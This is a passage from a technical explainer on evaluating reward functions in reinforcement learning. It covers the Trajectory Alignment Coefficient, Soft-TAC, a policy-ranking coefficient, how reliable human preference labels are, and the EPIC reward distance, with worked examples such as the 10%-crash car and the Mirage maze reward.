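$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward order the same way, and $Q$ is the number they order oppositely. $X_0$ is the number of pairs with equal returns where the person prefers one over the other. $Y_0$ is the number of pairs with different returns that the person considers equal. The formula omits pairs that are tied in both rankings. Without ties, it reduces to the ordinary tau, $(P-Q)/(P+Q)$. The person doesn't have to compare every pair, since the formula uses only the pairs they judged.

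Potential shaping lowers each return by the potential of the start state, so it leaves the coefficient unchanged if the two behaviours in each pair have the same distribution of start states. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for runs that never end, no possible shaping term changes the coefficient if and only if this condition holds.

In the delivery robot example, a run from the dock to room B has a return of 5.4, and a run that starts in the hallway and enters B has a return of 6. With the earlier potentials of 2 for the dock and 5 for the hallway, the returns become 3.4 and 1, so the order reverses. The ranking of clips cut from the middle of longer runs can also change, because their returns depend on the potential of the last state as well as the first.

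### A car that crashes on one trip in ten

Muslimani and her co-authors illustrate the coefficient with the example of a car trip. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. They add a policy that arrives safely on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10%, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

| Behaviour | Expected return | Order by return | Person's order |
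|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Crash on 10% of trips | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

A person would probably rather leave the car parked than accept a 10% chance of a crash. Four behaviours make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Both rankings put the safe trip first, so a car that could always drive safely would behave well under this reward, and watching it would not reveal the disagreement.

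The disagreement is about risk. If the car crashes on a share $q$ of its trips, driving has a higher return than parking as long as

$$10(1-q)-50q>0$$

This holds for any $q$ below one in six. At a 10% crash rate, the crash penalty must exceed 90 for the reward's ranking to match the person's, because 0.9 × 10 minus a tenth of the penalty is negative only above that value.

Raising the penalty to 100 would bring the coefficient to 1, but a car that crashed on one trip in twelve would still have a higher return than a parked one. Someone who would accept one crash in 10,000 trips needs a penalty of about 100,000. Both penalties rank the original four behaviours the same way, so the evaluator has to ask about rarer crashes too. Without the risky policy, the coefficient would have been 1 from the start. A single clip can't show how often that policy crashes, so the person needs to be told the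 rate or shown a batch of trips.

The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight. Suppose another reward gives −1 for a safe trip, perhaps because the fuel penalty outweighs the arrival bonus, and keeps 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. This reward reverses only one pair, the safe trip and the parked car, so it also scores 0.67. The best policy under it never leaves the parking space. An evaluator should check which pairs the two rankings disagree on as well as the coefficient.

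Ties matter most for sparse rewards, which are given only for success. A reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise gives the parked car and the crash the same return. Compared with the same person's ranking, this reward's ranking has four agreements, one reversal and one tie, so its coefficient is 3/√(6 × 5), or about 0.55. Ignoring the tied pair would give 0.6.

### Which trajectories, and how many

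The choice of trajectories limits what the comparison can find. Muslimani and colleagues suggest taking them from agents partly trained on different rewards, from human demonstrations, or from policies that imitate people. In their own tests on Hungry Thirsty, the food-and-water grid, they stopped agents partway through training and took four runs from each of the low, middle and high ranges of the true metric.

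They also checked how many trajectories were enough. They computed the coefficients of 54 rewards on 1,200 trajectories, repeated this on small subsets, and measured how similarly the two sets of coefficients ranked the rewards.

| Trajectories | Possible pairs | Average Kendall's tau with the full set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 300 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.98 |

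A person can feasibly rank twelve trajectories, and those twelve recovered most of the ordering. But the small and large sets came from the same kind of agent in one fixed layout. If those agents never showed some behaviour, neither set could reveal a fault in how a reward scores it.

### Two studies with practitioners

In the 2025 study, 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning chose between pairs of rewards for the food-and-water grid. Each person worked under three conditions: seeing only the rewards, seeing the rewards and the coefficients, and seeing both plus a plot of how each reward's ranking differed from the expert's. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better on the true metric.

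Participants chose correctly 65% of the time with the rewards alone, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with the coefficient and plot. They rated their workload on a seven-point scale at 3.19 with the rewards alone, 1.96 with the coefficient, and 1.83 with the coefficient and plot. They also tended to finish faster with either form of help, in about 330 to 390 seconds instead of 660, but those differences weren't statistically significant, and the times didn't include collecting a ranking.

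Muslimani and colleagues generated the "expert" ranking in this study from the true metric, not from a person's judgments, and the same metric decided which choices were correct. The result shows that practitioners can use the coefficient, and that a score based on a metric helps them predict that metric. It provides little evidence about preferences that the metric leaves out. The choices were also rather stark, since in 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward ended up with fewer than two steps without hunger, out of 200.

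In the second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used human judgements and a harder task. They asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to touch down between two flags. The weights covered distance, speed, tilt, leg contact, the two kinds of engine, crashing and landing safely. One of the researchers had picked the better video clip in each of 148 pairs. Participants saw 15 of these pairs and tried to match the researcher's choices.

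All participants could see the returns of both clips in each pair, updated whenever they changed a weight. Six of them, chosen at random, also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on these six participants' final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five's rewards. The six also reported a workload about 30% lower than the other five did.

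The individual results are more informative here than the averages over five and six people. They appear below in order of the coefficient, together with the reward that comes with Lunar Lander.

| Who set the weights | Coefficient | Landing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without the coefficient | 0.24 | 0% |
| Without the coefficient | 0.41 | 0% |
| With the coefficient | 0.42 | 0% |
| Without the coefficient | 0.61 | 0% |
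| With the coefficient | 0.62 | 100% |
| Lunar Lander's own reward | 0.62 | 100% |
| Without the coefficient | 0.64 | 99% |
| Without the coefficient | 0.68 | 0% |
| With the coefficient | 0.73 | 17% |
| With the coefficient | 0.75 | 60% |
| With the coefficient | 0.76 | 100% |
| With the coefficient | 0.81 | 99% |

One person accounts for all the landings in the group without the coefficient, and a second success there would have doubled the group's average. The four rewards with the lowest coefficients produced no landings (the lowest gave crashing a weight of +20), so a low coefficient looks like a useful warning. But between 0.62 and 0.75, the coefficient hardly predicts the landing rate.

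There are at least two reasons for the mismatch. First, the reward that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It ranked the clips fairly well, but an untrained agent seldom lands by accident and so has little to learn from. Second, the researcher who judged the clips cared about more than landing. For instance, they preferred a quick crash to a long hover followed by a crash, because it saved fuel. Lunar Lander's own reward may rank such clips differently and still train an agent to land every time.

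The study scored the finished rewards only by landing rate. It therefore gives some evidence that the coefficient helps people write rewards that succeed at the task, but it didn't test whether the resulting agents also satisfied the rest of the researcher's preferences.

### Soft-TAC

Even with the coefficient, participants in the 2026 study changed their weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore looked for a way to let an algorithm raise the coefficient directly. The usual method, gradient descent, needs a score that changes smoothly as the weights change, whereas the coefficient stays constant until some pair switches order and then jumps. Their replacement, Soft-TAC, smooths out the jumps:

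$$\tilde\sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}y_k\tanh\!\Big(\alpha\big[G(\tau_k^{(1)})-G(\tau_k^{(2)})\big]\Big)$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, and $G$ is the return under the reward being learned. The label $y_k$ is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory of pair $k$ and −1 if they preferred the second. Because tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, a pair that the reward ranks by a wide margin contributes nearly 1 if the ranking matches the person's preference and nearly −1 if it doesn't. As $\alpha$ grows, the curve approaches a step and Soft-TAC approaches the coefficient itself.

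The standard alternative, cross-entropy loss, assumes that people choose the trajectory with the higher return more reliably as the gap between the returns widens. It heavily penalises a reward that gets a pair wrong by a wide margin. Soft-TAC barely adjusts the reward to fix such pairs, because tanh is almost flat at wide margins, and this helps if the label was a mistake. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, wrong labels don't change which reward is best, provided each label is more likely right than wrong and some reward fits all the correct ones, though their experiments used $\alpha = 1$.

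The same property can be harmful if the outlying pair is the important one. In the driving example, the reward ranks the risky policy above parking by a margin of 4. With $\alpha=1$, the slope of tanh there is about 0.001, while the slope of the cross-entropy loss is 0.98. A learner using Soft-TAC would barely adjust the reward to correct the only pair that reveals the person's attitude to risk.

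The experimental results were mixed. On Lunar Lander, rewards learned with Soft-TAC led to landings in 70% of runs, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, but with ten training runs of each, the difference could be due to chance. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the two losses performed about equally, and training on either learned reward produced less than half the return of training on the benchmark's own reward.

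The clearest differences came from the racing game Gran Turismo 7. With labels that favoured faster laps, agents trained on the Soft-TAC reward averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, against 277.7 for those trained on the cross-entropy reward. Yet the two rewards had almost identical alignment coefficients, 0.97 and 0.965. They differed mainly in the weight they gave to progress along the track, about 7 in one and 0.5 in the other. Two rewards can evidently rank a fixed set of runs almost identically and still produce agents that drive differently.

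In a second racing experiment, the researchers wanted a timid driver, and the Soft-TAC reward produced one, with about one collision per race against 4.4 under the default reward. But its coefficient was about −0.27, meaning it ranked most of the labelled pairs in the wrong order. A designer who relied on the coefficient alone would have rejected this reward. The learning algorithm could adjust only the weights for overtaking and collisions, and it could not penalise overtaking, which may be why no better ranking was available.

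### Rankings generated from demonstrations

Wang, Ou and colleagues argue in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (AAAI 2026) that a set of pairwise choices is too coarse to separate good rewards from fairly good ones. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient compares a reward with a series of policies ranked automatically rather than by a person.

The ranking comes from an assumption. In each pair of trajectories, one is chosen and one is rejected, and the method treats all the chosen ones as the work of an expert who is optimal under the unknown true reward. From them it estimates $Q^E(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and letting the expert continue. It then trains a first policy to imitate the rejected trajectories, and moves it towards the expert in steps:

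$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q^E(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

Each step raises the probability of the actions the expert values, and here $\alpha$ sets how small the steps are. Later policies count as better than earlier ones. To test a reward, the method runs every policy from each pair's start state, ranks the policies by their average return under that reward, and compares this ranking with the order of the series. It measures the agreement with Spearman's correlation, another rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, and averages the results over all pairs to get the final score.

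Wang and colleagues tested five rewards in each of two environments. They started from the true reward and added a small or large bonus for an unrelated second goal, such as visiting a particular square of a grid.

| Reward | Trajectory coefficient, grid | Policy coefficient, grid | Trajectory coefficient, running robot | Policy coefficient, running robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
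| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small second bonus | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large second bonus | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random reward | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient missed the second goal completely. Wang and colleagues blame pairwise comparison, but the choice of trajectories probably matters more. Every pair consisted of one run by a fully trained agent and one by a half-trained agent, and both agents had learned from the true reward. No run showed an agent deliberately giving up the main goal for the bonus. A person who compared such a run with a normal one would have exposed the fault, which is why the first step of the procedure requires different kinds of bad behaviour.

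The policy coefficient can also miss some faults in a reward. In the hallway robot example, suppose the expert always enters A, the rejected policy mostly enters C, and $\alpha$ is 4. The correct rewards for A, B and C are 10, 6 and 1, and the faulty reward swaps the values for B and C.

| Policy | Chance of A, B, C | Value, correct reward | Value, faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10%, 30%, 60% | 3.4 | 4.9 |
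| Second | 37%, 40%, 23% | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Third | 68%, 28%, 5% | 8.5 | 7.3 |

The values rise in both columns, so the faulty reward gets a perfect score. All the policies lie on a path towards A, and along that path the gain from entering A more often hides the error about B and C. Asking the person one direct question about B and C would reveal the error.

The ranking itself can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues state that every exact step improves the policy, but an exact step can make it worse, because $Q^E$ is the value of an action if the expert takes over afterwards. Suppose a detour is worth 5, and a shortcut is worth 10 to a driver who handles its sharp bend and −100 to one who doesn't. A policy that takes the shortcut half the time, and handles the bend once in a thousand attempts, has a value of −47.4. After one step with $\alpha=100$, its value falls to −48.6, because it takes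 the shortcut more often and still almost always fails at the bend. Steps that made the policy worse were probably rare in the two test environments, where the true rewards scored 0.98 and 0.99.

Wang and colleagues note that their estimate of $Q^E$ becomes unreliable with few trajectories, and that a high score supports a reward only in the situations the trajectories cover. The method is efficient for comparing many rewards because the series of policies has to be built only once. But it measures agreement with a demonstrated way of doing the task, so the ranking leaves out any preference that the demonstrations don't show.

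### How far to trust the preferences

All of these measures assume that a person chooses the trajectory with the higher return under their own true reward, but people may choose on some other basis. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this assumption in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move on ordinary road, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 at its destination. Participants learned these values first, so the researchers could check each choice against the actual returns.

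Most of the clips were three moves long. In the four control groups that received no special guidance on how to choose, the choices matched the returns only 49% to 60% of the time. Some of the misses are probably ties, since short clips often have equal returns. The choices matched a second measure, regret, more often, at 56% to 73%. The regret of a clip is the amount by which its moves fall short of the best possible ones:

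$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

$V^*$ is the best return still achievable from a state, and this form of the definition holds if actions have predictable results. Suppose the vehicle picks up a coin in one clip while driving away from its destination, for a return of −2, and drives towards the destination without a coin in another, for −3. The first clip has the higher return, but many people would choose the second because it brings the vehicle closer to the 50 points. An evaluator who computed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from such clips would give a correct reward a lower score.

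In a predictable environment, this problem goes away if the person compares complete runs that start in the same state. The $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$ terms are then equal and the $V^*(s_{\text{end}})$ terms are zero, so the run with less regret also has the higher return. Using such runs also satisfies the condition for invariance to shaping.

The same problem returns when outcomes depend on chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that winning a lottery is better than losing one, even though buying the ticket was a poor decision. Similarly, one person may rate a reckless trip that ended safely by its outcome, while another rates it by the driving. Comparing policies by the probabilities of their outcomes, as in the example of the car that crashes on 10% of trips, avoids having to judge a lucky run.

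The wording of the question also affects the answers. When the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", the share of choices that matched the returns rose from 55% to 65%. Asking about better decision-making left agreement with regret at about 69%. In a version of the game with random teleportation, one question was meant to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up, but it moved the choices significantly closer to regret. Each condition had only nine or ten participants, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

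Training worked better than rewording. Participants who learned to compare clips by their score so far matched the returns 75% of the time, against 54% without training. But when asked how often they agreed with that rule, they gave it an average of 4.2 out of 7, while those trained on regret gave theirs 6.3, so some in the first group were apparently applying a rule they only half accepted. That may be acceptable for collecting consistent training data, but an evaluator wants to know what people prefer. Teaching participants the point values, as this experiment did, would also make an evaluation circular, because they could apply the reward being tested.

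Many participants did not understand the game well enough to judge it. The researchers discarded data from 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the rewording experiment because those people failed a comprehension test or preferred a clip with the worst possible ending. The participants were paid volunteers recruited online, and a designer judging their own task should do better. An evaluator can still include a few pairs with an obvious answer as a check. Repeating some pairs later in the session would show how consistent the person is, which limits how often a reward can be expected to agree with them.

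## Computing the distance between two reward functions

A person can judge a few dozen pairs of trajectories in one session. If the evaluator has a second reward function, such as a benchmark's reference reward, a computer can compare the two on millions of single transitions (a state, an action and the next state) without training a policy. Gleave and colleagues developed what they believe was the first method of this kind, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). EPIC gives a distance from 0 to 1, which is 0 for rewards that differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping.

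EPIC converts both rewards to a canonical form, which removes any shaping. It then measures how strongly the two canonical rewards correlate over a chosen set of transitions.

### Two states and three rewards

Suppose an agent is always in one of two states, x and y, and each action picks the next state. Reward A gives 1 whenever the next state is y, even if the agent is already there. Reward B is A plus shaping, with a potential of 2 at y, a potential of 0 at x and a discount factor of 0.9. Under B, moving from x to y therefore gives 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 2.8. Reward C gives 1 for each change of state.

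| Transition | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x to y | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |
| y to x | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| y to y | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

A and B rank all policies identically, although their numbers look different. C describes a different task. An agent trained on C goes back and forth forever, while an agent trained on A goes to y and stays there. Both agents reach y on their first step from x, so a task-success metric based on whether the agent ever reached y passes both.

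### Removing the shaping

Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for leaving state $s$, and $\bar m$ the average of $m$ over all states. The canonical form of a reward $R$ is

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\,\bar m$$

To compute the averages, the evaluator picks one distribution over states and one over actions. The evaluator then draws the current state and the next state independently from the state distribution.

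Adding a potential $\Phi$ to the reward changes each of the four terms, and the changes sum to zero. In the table, $\mu$ is the average potential over all states.

| Term | Change caused by shaping |
|---|---|
| $R(s,a,s')$ | $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ |
| $\gamma\,m(s')$ | $\gamma^2\mu-\gamma\Phi(s')$ |
| $-m(s)$ | $\Phi(s)-\gamma\mu$ |
| $-\gamma\,\bar m$ | $\gamma\mu-\gamma^2\mu$ |

Raising the potential of the current state lowers the reward for every move out of it, and therefore $m(s)$, by the same amount, so subtracting $m(s)$ cancels the change. The second term similarly cancels the effect of the next state's potential. The last term removes what remains, which depends only on the average potential, and also cancels any constant added to every reward.

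In the example, B's average reward is 1.4 for leaving x, −0.6 for leaving y, and 0.4 overall. Its canonical value for the move from x to y is 2.8 + 0.9 × (−0.6) − 1.4 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.5. The same formula gives the other values.

| Transition | Canonical A | Canonical B | Canonical C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x to y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y to x | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| y to y | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

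A and B are now identical. In every column, the two moves out of each state average zero. In their conference slides, Gleave and colleagues describe a reward's canonical form as the shaped and shifted version that averages zero over the moves out of every state.

### From correlation to distance

The second stage computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards, which ignores their scale, and converts it into a distance:

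$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Perfectly correlated rewards have a distance of 0, and exactly opposed rewards have a distance of 1. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71, not 0.5, because the formula takes a square root. Small distances require a very high correlation. A distance of 0.22 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9, and a distance of 0.1 to 0.98.

With equal weight on the four transitions, the original values of A and B have a correlation of 0.81 and a distance of about 0.31. Skipping the canonical form would therefore make these two equivalent rewards look noticeably different, although their EPIC distance is 0. The canonical forms of A and C have a correlation of 0, so their distance is 0.71, the value for unrelated rewards, even though the two agents scored the same on the success metric.

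### Choosing the transitions

The coverage distribution determines how much each transition counts in the correlation. In the example, A and C agree on every move out of x and have opposite values on every move out of y. If moves out of y have a share $q$ of the weight, split equally between the two moves, and the canonical forms don't change, the distance between A and C is $\sqrt q$.

| Weight on moves out of y | Distance from A to C |
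|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 0% | 0 |

An evaluator who sampled only the first moves of runs starting in x would conclude that A and C are equivalent. With 1% of the weight on y, the distance is only 0.10, even though the two rewards give opposite incentives in y, where an agent trained on A spends every step after its first.

Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions, for example by recording what an agent does when it picks actions at random. They advise against giving weight to impossible transitions, since differences between the reward functions on those transitions may never matter.

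The canonical form uses impossible transitions because it draws the next state independently of the current one. In a maze, for example, it averages in rewards for teleporting across the map. Gleave and colleagues allow this deliberately because a change to the environment could make such transitions possible. But a learned reward's values for these transitions are guesses, since its training data doesn't include them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) tries to avoid this problem with a different canonical form.

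### Estimating the distance from samples

With a handful of states, a computer can calculate every average exactly. In larger environments, Gleave and colleagues estimate the distance in four steps:

1. Draw a batch of transitions from the coverage distribution.
2. Draw a second batch of state-action pairs from the distributions used for the canonical form.
3. For each transition in the first batch, estimate $m(s)$ and $m(s')$ by averaging the reward over the second batch, with the sampled states serving as next states.
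4. Compute the correlation of the two canonical rewards over the first batch, and convert it into a distance.

The last term of the canonical form is a constant, so it doesn't affect the correlation and the program can leave it out. The amount of computation grows with the product of the two batch sizes. With 4,096 samples in each batch, each estimate requires about 17 million pairings.

Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons among five rewards for PointMass, a simulated task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach its centre. With small batches, the comparisons took 17 seconds in total, and every 95% confidence interval was at most 0.023 wide. With batches of 32,768, they took almost two hours, and the widest interval was 0.006. Training three policies on each of the five rewards would have taken about four hours.

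### What a small distance guarantees

If two rewards are close enough, an agent that optimises one of them loses little under the other. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_C$ be optimal policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_C$, and let $G_A$ be the expected return under $R_A$. Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$G_A(\pi_A)-G_A(\pi_C)\le\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D(R_A,R_C)$$

The left side is the regret, which is the return under $R_A$ lost by following the policy meant for $R_C$. The coverage condition requires that neither policy make a transition more than $K$ times as often, at any time step, as it occurs in the coverage distribution. If the coverage distribution omits a transition that one of the policies makes, no finite $K$ satisfies this condition and the theorem does not bound the regret.

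Gleave (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, specifies that the norm $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is taken over the coverage distribution, so it is the root mean square of the reward under that distribution. The thesis also adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the coverage distribution must equal the one used for the canonical form. It must therefore include impossible transitions whenever the canonical form does.

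The proof starts by scaling both canonical rewards to the same size. Their average absolute difference over the coverage distribution is at most twice the EPIC distance $D$. A policy visits each transition at most $K$ times as often as it occurs in that distribution, so the policy's returns under the two scaled rewards differ by at most $2KD/(1-\gamma)$. The policy $\pi_C$ is at least as good as $\pi_A$ under the second reward, so under the first it can be worse by at most twice that bound. Converting back to the original scale multiplies the bound by at most $4\lVert R_A\rVert_2$, giving a constant of 16.

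The two-state example shows how loose the result is. Rewards A and C ignore the action, so the evaluator can count just the four moves between states, each with a weight of 1/4. An agent trained on A certainly moves from x to y on its first step, so $K$ is 4. The norm of A is the square root of 1/2, or about 0.71. The bound is therefore

$$\frac{16\times4\times0.71\times0.71}{1-0.9}\approx320$$

The theorem formally treats the actions as separate, which doubles $K$ and raises the bound to 640. The actual regret from x is 4.7, because the agent trained on A earns a return of 10 and the one trained on C earns 5.3. Regret here cannot exceed 10, so a bound of 320 is uninformative. The bound would fall below 10 only at distances under about 0.022, which means a correlation above 0.999. Replacing the proof's upper estimate of the size of canonical A with the actual size, 0.5, still gives a bound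 of 57.

The theorem establishes that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, under any dynamics that meet the coverage condition. There is no matching lower bound, because regret can be zero however far apart the rewards are. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that sends the agent to a random state whatever it does, which makes all policies equally good. Skalse and colleagues later obtained a lower bound by making the distance depend on one environment's dynamics.

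### A cliff, and a penalty on effort

Gleave and colleagues first tried EPIC on reward functions they had written by hand. Two of these, Path and Cliff, give a reward of 4 for reaching a goal by walking along the middle row of a three-by-three grid. Both give −1 for stepping into the row above. The reward for stepping into the row below is −1 in Path and −4 in Cliff.

If every move succeeds, the best policy under both rewards is to walk straight along the middle. The rollout method could then wrongly show the rewards as equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. The difference changes behaviour if the floor is slippery, because the best policy under Cliff is then to walk along the top row, incurring a penalty of 1 per step to stay away from the drop.

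In PointMass, an environment with continuous motion, one reward gave 1 near the centre of a line, and another added shaping to it. The EPIC distance between them was less than 0.001. Correlating the returns of whole episodes instead gave a distance of 0.56, because the episodes began in different places and shaping shifts each return by the potential of its start state. A version of the original reward with an added penalty on acceleration was 0.51 away from it. The penalty encodes a preference about how the agent reaches the centre, so a metric that only records whether the agent arrives would not detect that the penalty was missing.

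### Four learned rewards in a maze

The main experiment used PointMaze, in which an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained four reward models on data generated from the true reward. One learned from the reward values themselves and another from comparisons between trajectories. The other two inferred a reward from an expert's demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy together. They wrote the fifth reward, Mirage, by hand to make the measure give a misleading result.

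They computed each reward's distance from the true one with three kinds of coverage: runs by a random agent, runs by an expert, and runs that switched between the two. Then they trained new agents on every reward, both in the original maze and in a test maze with the wall in a different position. The returns below are under the true reward, averaged over nine training runs.

| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, test maze |
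|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| From reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| From comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| From demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| From demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

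For the four learned rewards, the distance clearly separated the good from the bad, and all three kinds of coverage ranked them in the same order. The distances came from the original maze alone but still predicted which rewards would fail in the test maze, where a policy from the original maze would run into the wall. The distance also tracked regret closely at intermediate stages of reward training.

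A small difference in return is weak evidence of which reward is more accurate, because returns partly depend on how easily an agent learns from a reward, as the Hungry Thirsty experiments showed. In the test maze, too, agents trained on the reward learned from comparisons did better than agents trained on the true reward.

A policy can succeed even when the reward learned alongside it is wrong, as happened with the two rewards inferred from demonstrations. The policies trained alongside them scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as agents trained on the true reward. An evaluator who watched only those policies would have approved both rewards. But new agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. On the transitions an expert makes, one of the rewards had a distance of 0.93 from the true reward, which means it was negatively correlated with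 the true reward there.

The regret bound does not explain these results. Gleave notes in the thesis that it does not apply to PointMaze, because the coverage distribution differed from the one used for the canonical form. The predictive success is an empirical finding from one maze task with simulated feedback. Gleave expects reward models trained on real human data to be further from the true reward, and the ranking of the learning methods could also change.

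### Mirage

Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one false goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the true goal. The false goal is far from the agent's start, on the other side of the wall. A random agent rarely reaches it, and an expert gains nothing by going there.

With random coverage, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than that of any learned reward. With expert coverage, it was 0.00005. Yet agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Only the mixed coverage revealed the problem, with a distance of 0.397. In the mixed runs, the expert's actions often took the agent around the wall, and the random actions then moved it off the direct route.

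The confidence intervals were a partial warning. With random coverage, the interval for Mirage ran from 0.003 to 0.035, compared with 0.0355 to 0.0361 for the reward learned from values. An interval as wide as Mirage's suggests that a few rarely sampled transitions account for most of the difference. With expert coverage, the interval was no warning, because even its upper end was 0.00009.

Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately poor coverage distributions, including states drawn without regard to the maze and runs by an agent heading for the wrong corner. None of them gave Mirage a distance above 0.043. One of them, which confined a random agent to a tiny square away from the goal, produced the opposite error by raising the distance of the best learned reward from 0.036 to 0.705, as if it were unrelated to the true reward. The true reward probably varies so little within the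 square that small errors dominate the correlation. The rule of thumb in the conference slides, that narrow coverage makes rewards look too similar, therefore has exceptions.

Every test that samples behaviour, including the rollout method, can miss flaws in the reward that the sampled behaviour never reaches. An agent trained on Mirage might reveal the false goal, but only if it reaches that goal while exploring. Combining runs from several sources is a practical precaution. The sources should include agents trained on the reward under test, because training pushes them towards behaviour that it rewards too highly.

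### Which unintended preferences a distance reveals

A distance is most useful for checking preferences that the best policy never has to act on. The delivery robot's faulty reward, which swaps the values of rooms B and C, sends the robot to A just as the correct reward does. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.44 if both depend only on the place the robot enters and the evaluator gives equal weight to the drive to the hallway and the three room entries. Path and Cliff similarly differ in how much risk is worth taking. A distance can also detect a missing preference about style, such as the acceleration penalty.

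The squared distance is a quarter of the average squared difference between the two canonical rewards, after scaling both to a mean of zero and a variance of one. An evaluator can therefore list the transitions that contribute most, and use them to identify the preference behind the difference, which the distance alone does not reveal. For A and C, the whole distance comes from the two moves out of y, so the question is whether the agent should stay there.

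A large EPIC distance doesn't always mean that a reward is faulty. EPIC requires agreement in every environment, the strictest of the three standards, so it also counts differences that have no effect in the one environment the designer cares about. Two rewards that differ only by redistribution over next states, like the pair for the sticking door, have a distance above 0. In *A general framework for reward function distances*, Gleave and two co-authors later criticised EPIC for covering only some of the relevant transformations and failing seriously in some settings. EPIC can also miss a similarity that a person would see. For Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, the distance between every running reward and every backflipping reward was about 0.71, whether or not the two favoured the same direction.

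A zero distance can also mislead when runs can end. EPIC ignores a constant added to every step, so the bonus of 2 per step that made waiting in the hallway better than entering room A leaves the distance at 0. The evaluator can catch this by representing the end of a run as a final state where every further step has a reward of 0, and including that state in the coverage.

### Using a distance without a true reward

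One objection to measuring distance from the true reward is that an evaluator who had it would not need to test another reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distances mainly for data that already include true rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest two substitutes for the true reward, a proxy trained on human data and the largest cluster of learned rewards, which offer different amounts of assurance.

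The argument for a proxy rests on the triangle inequality, which EPIC satisfies. If $R$ is the true reward, $P$ the proxy and $\hat R$ the reward under test, then

$$D(\hat R,R)\le D(\hat R,P)+D(P,R)$$

If a proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward, a reward at distance 0.10 from the proxy is at most 0.15 from the true reward. This helps when the true reward exists but takes a lot of work to evaluate, because the evaluator can compare the proxy with it once and then test many rewards against the proxy. When the true reward exists only in people's judgement, nobody can calculate its distance from the proxy, $D(P,R)$, so the evaluator needs other evidence that the two are close, such as the proxy's agreement with people's rankings of new trajectories.

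Clustering is a weaker reply. Gleave and colleagues argue that inspecting one reward function closely would give some assurance about the others in its cluster. But the regret bound is loose, which limits that assurance, and Gleave concedes in the thesis that clustering "cannot tell us if any of these learned models are correct".

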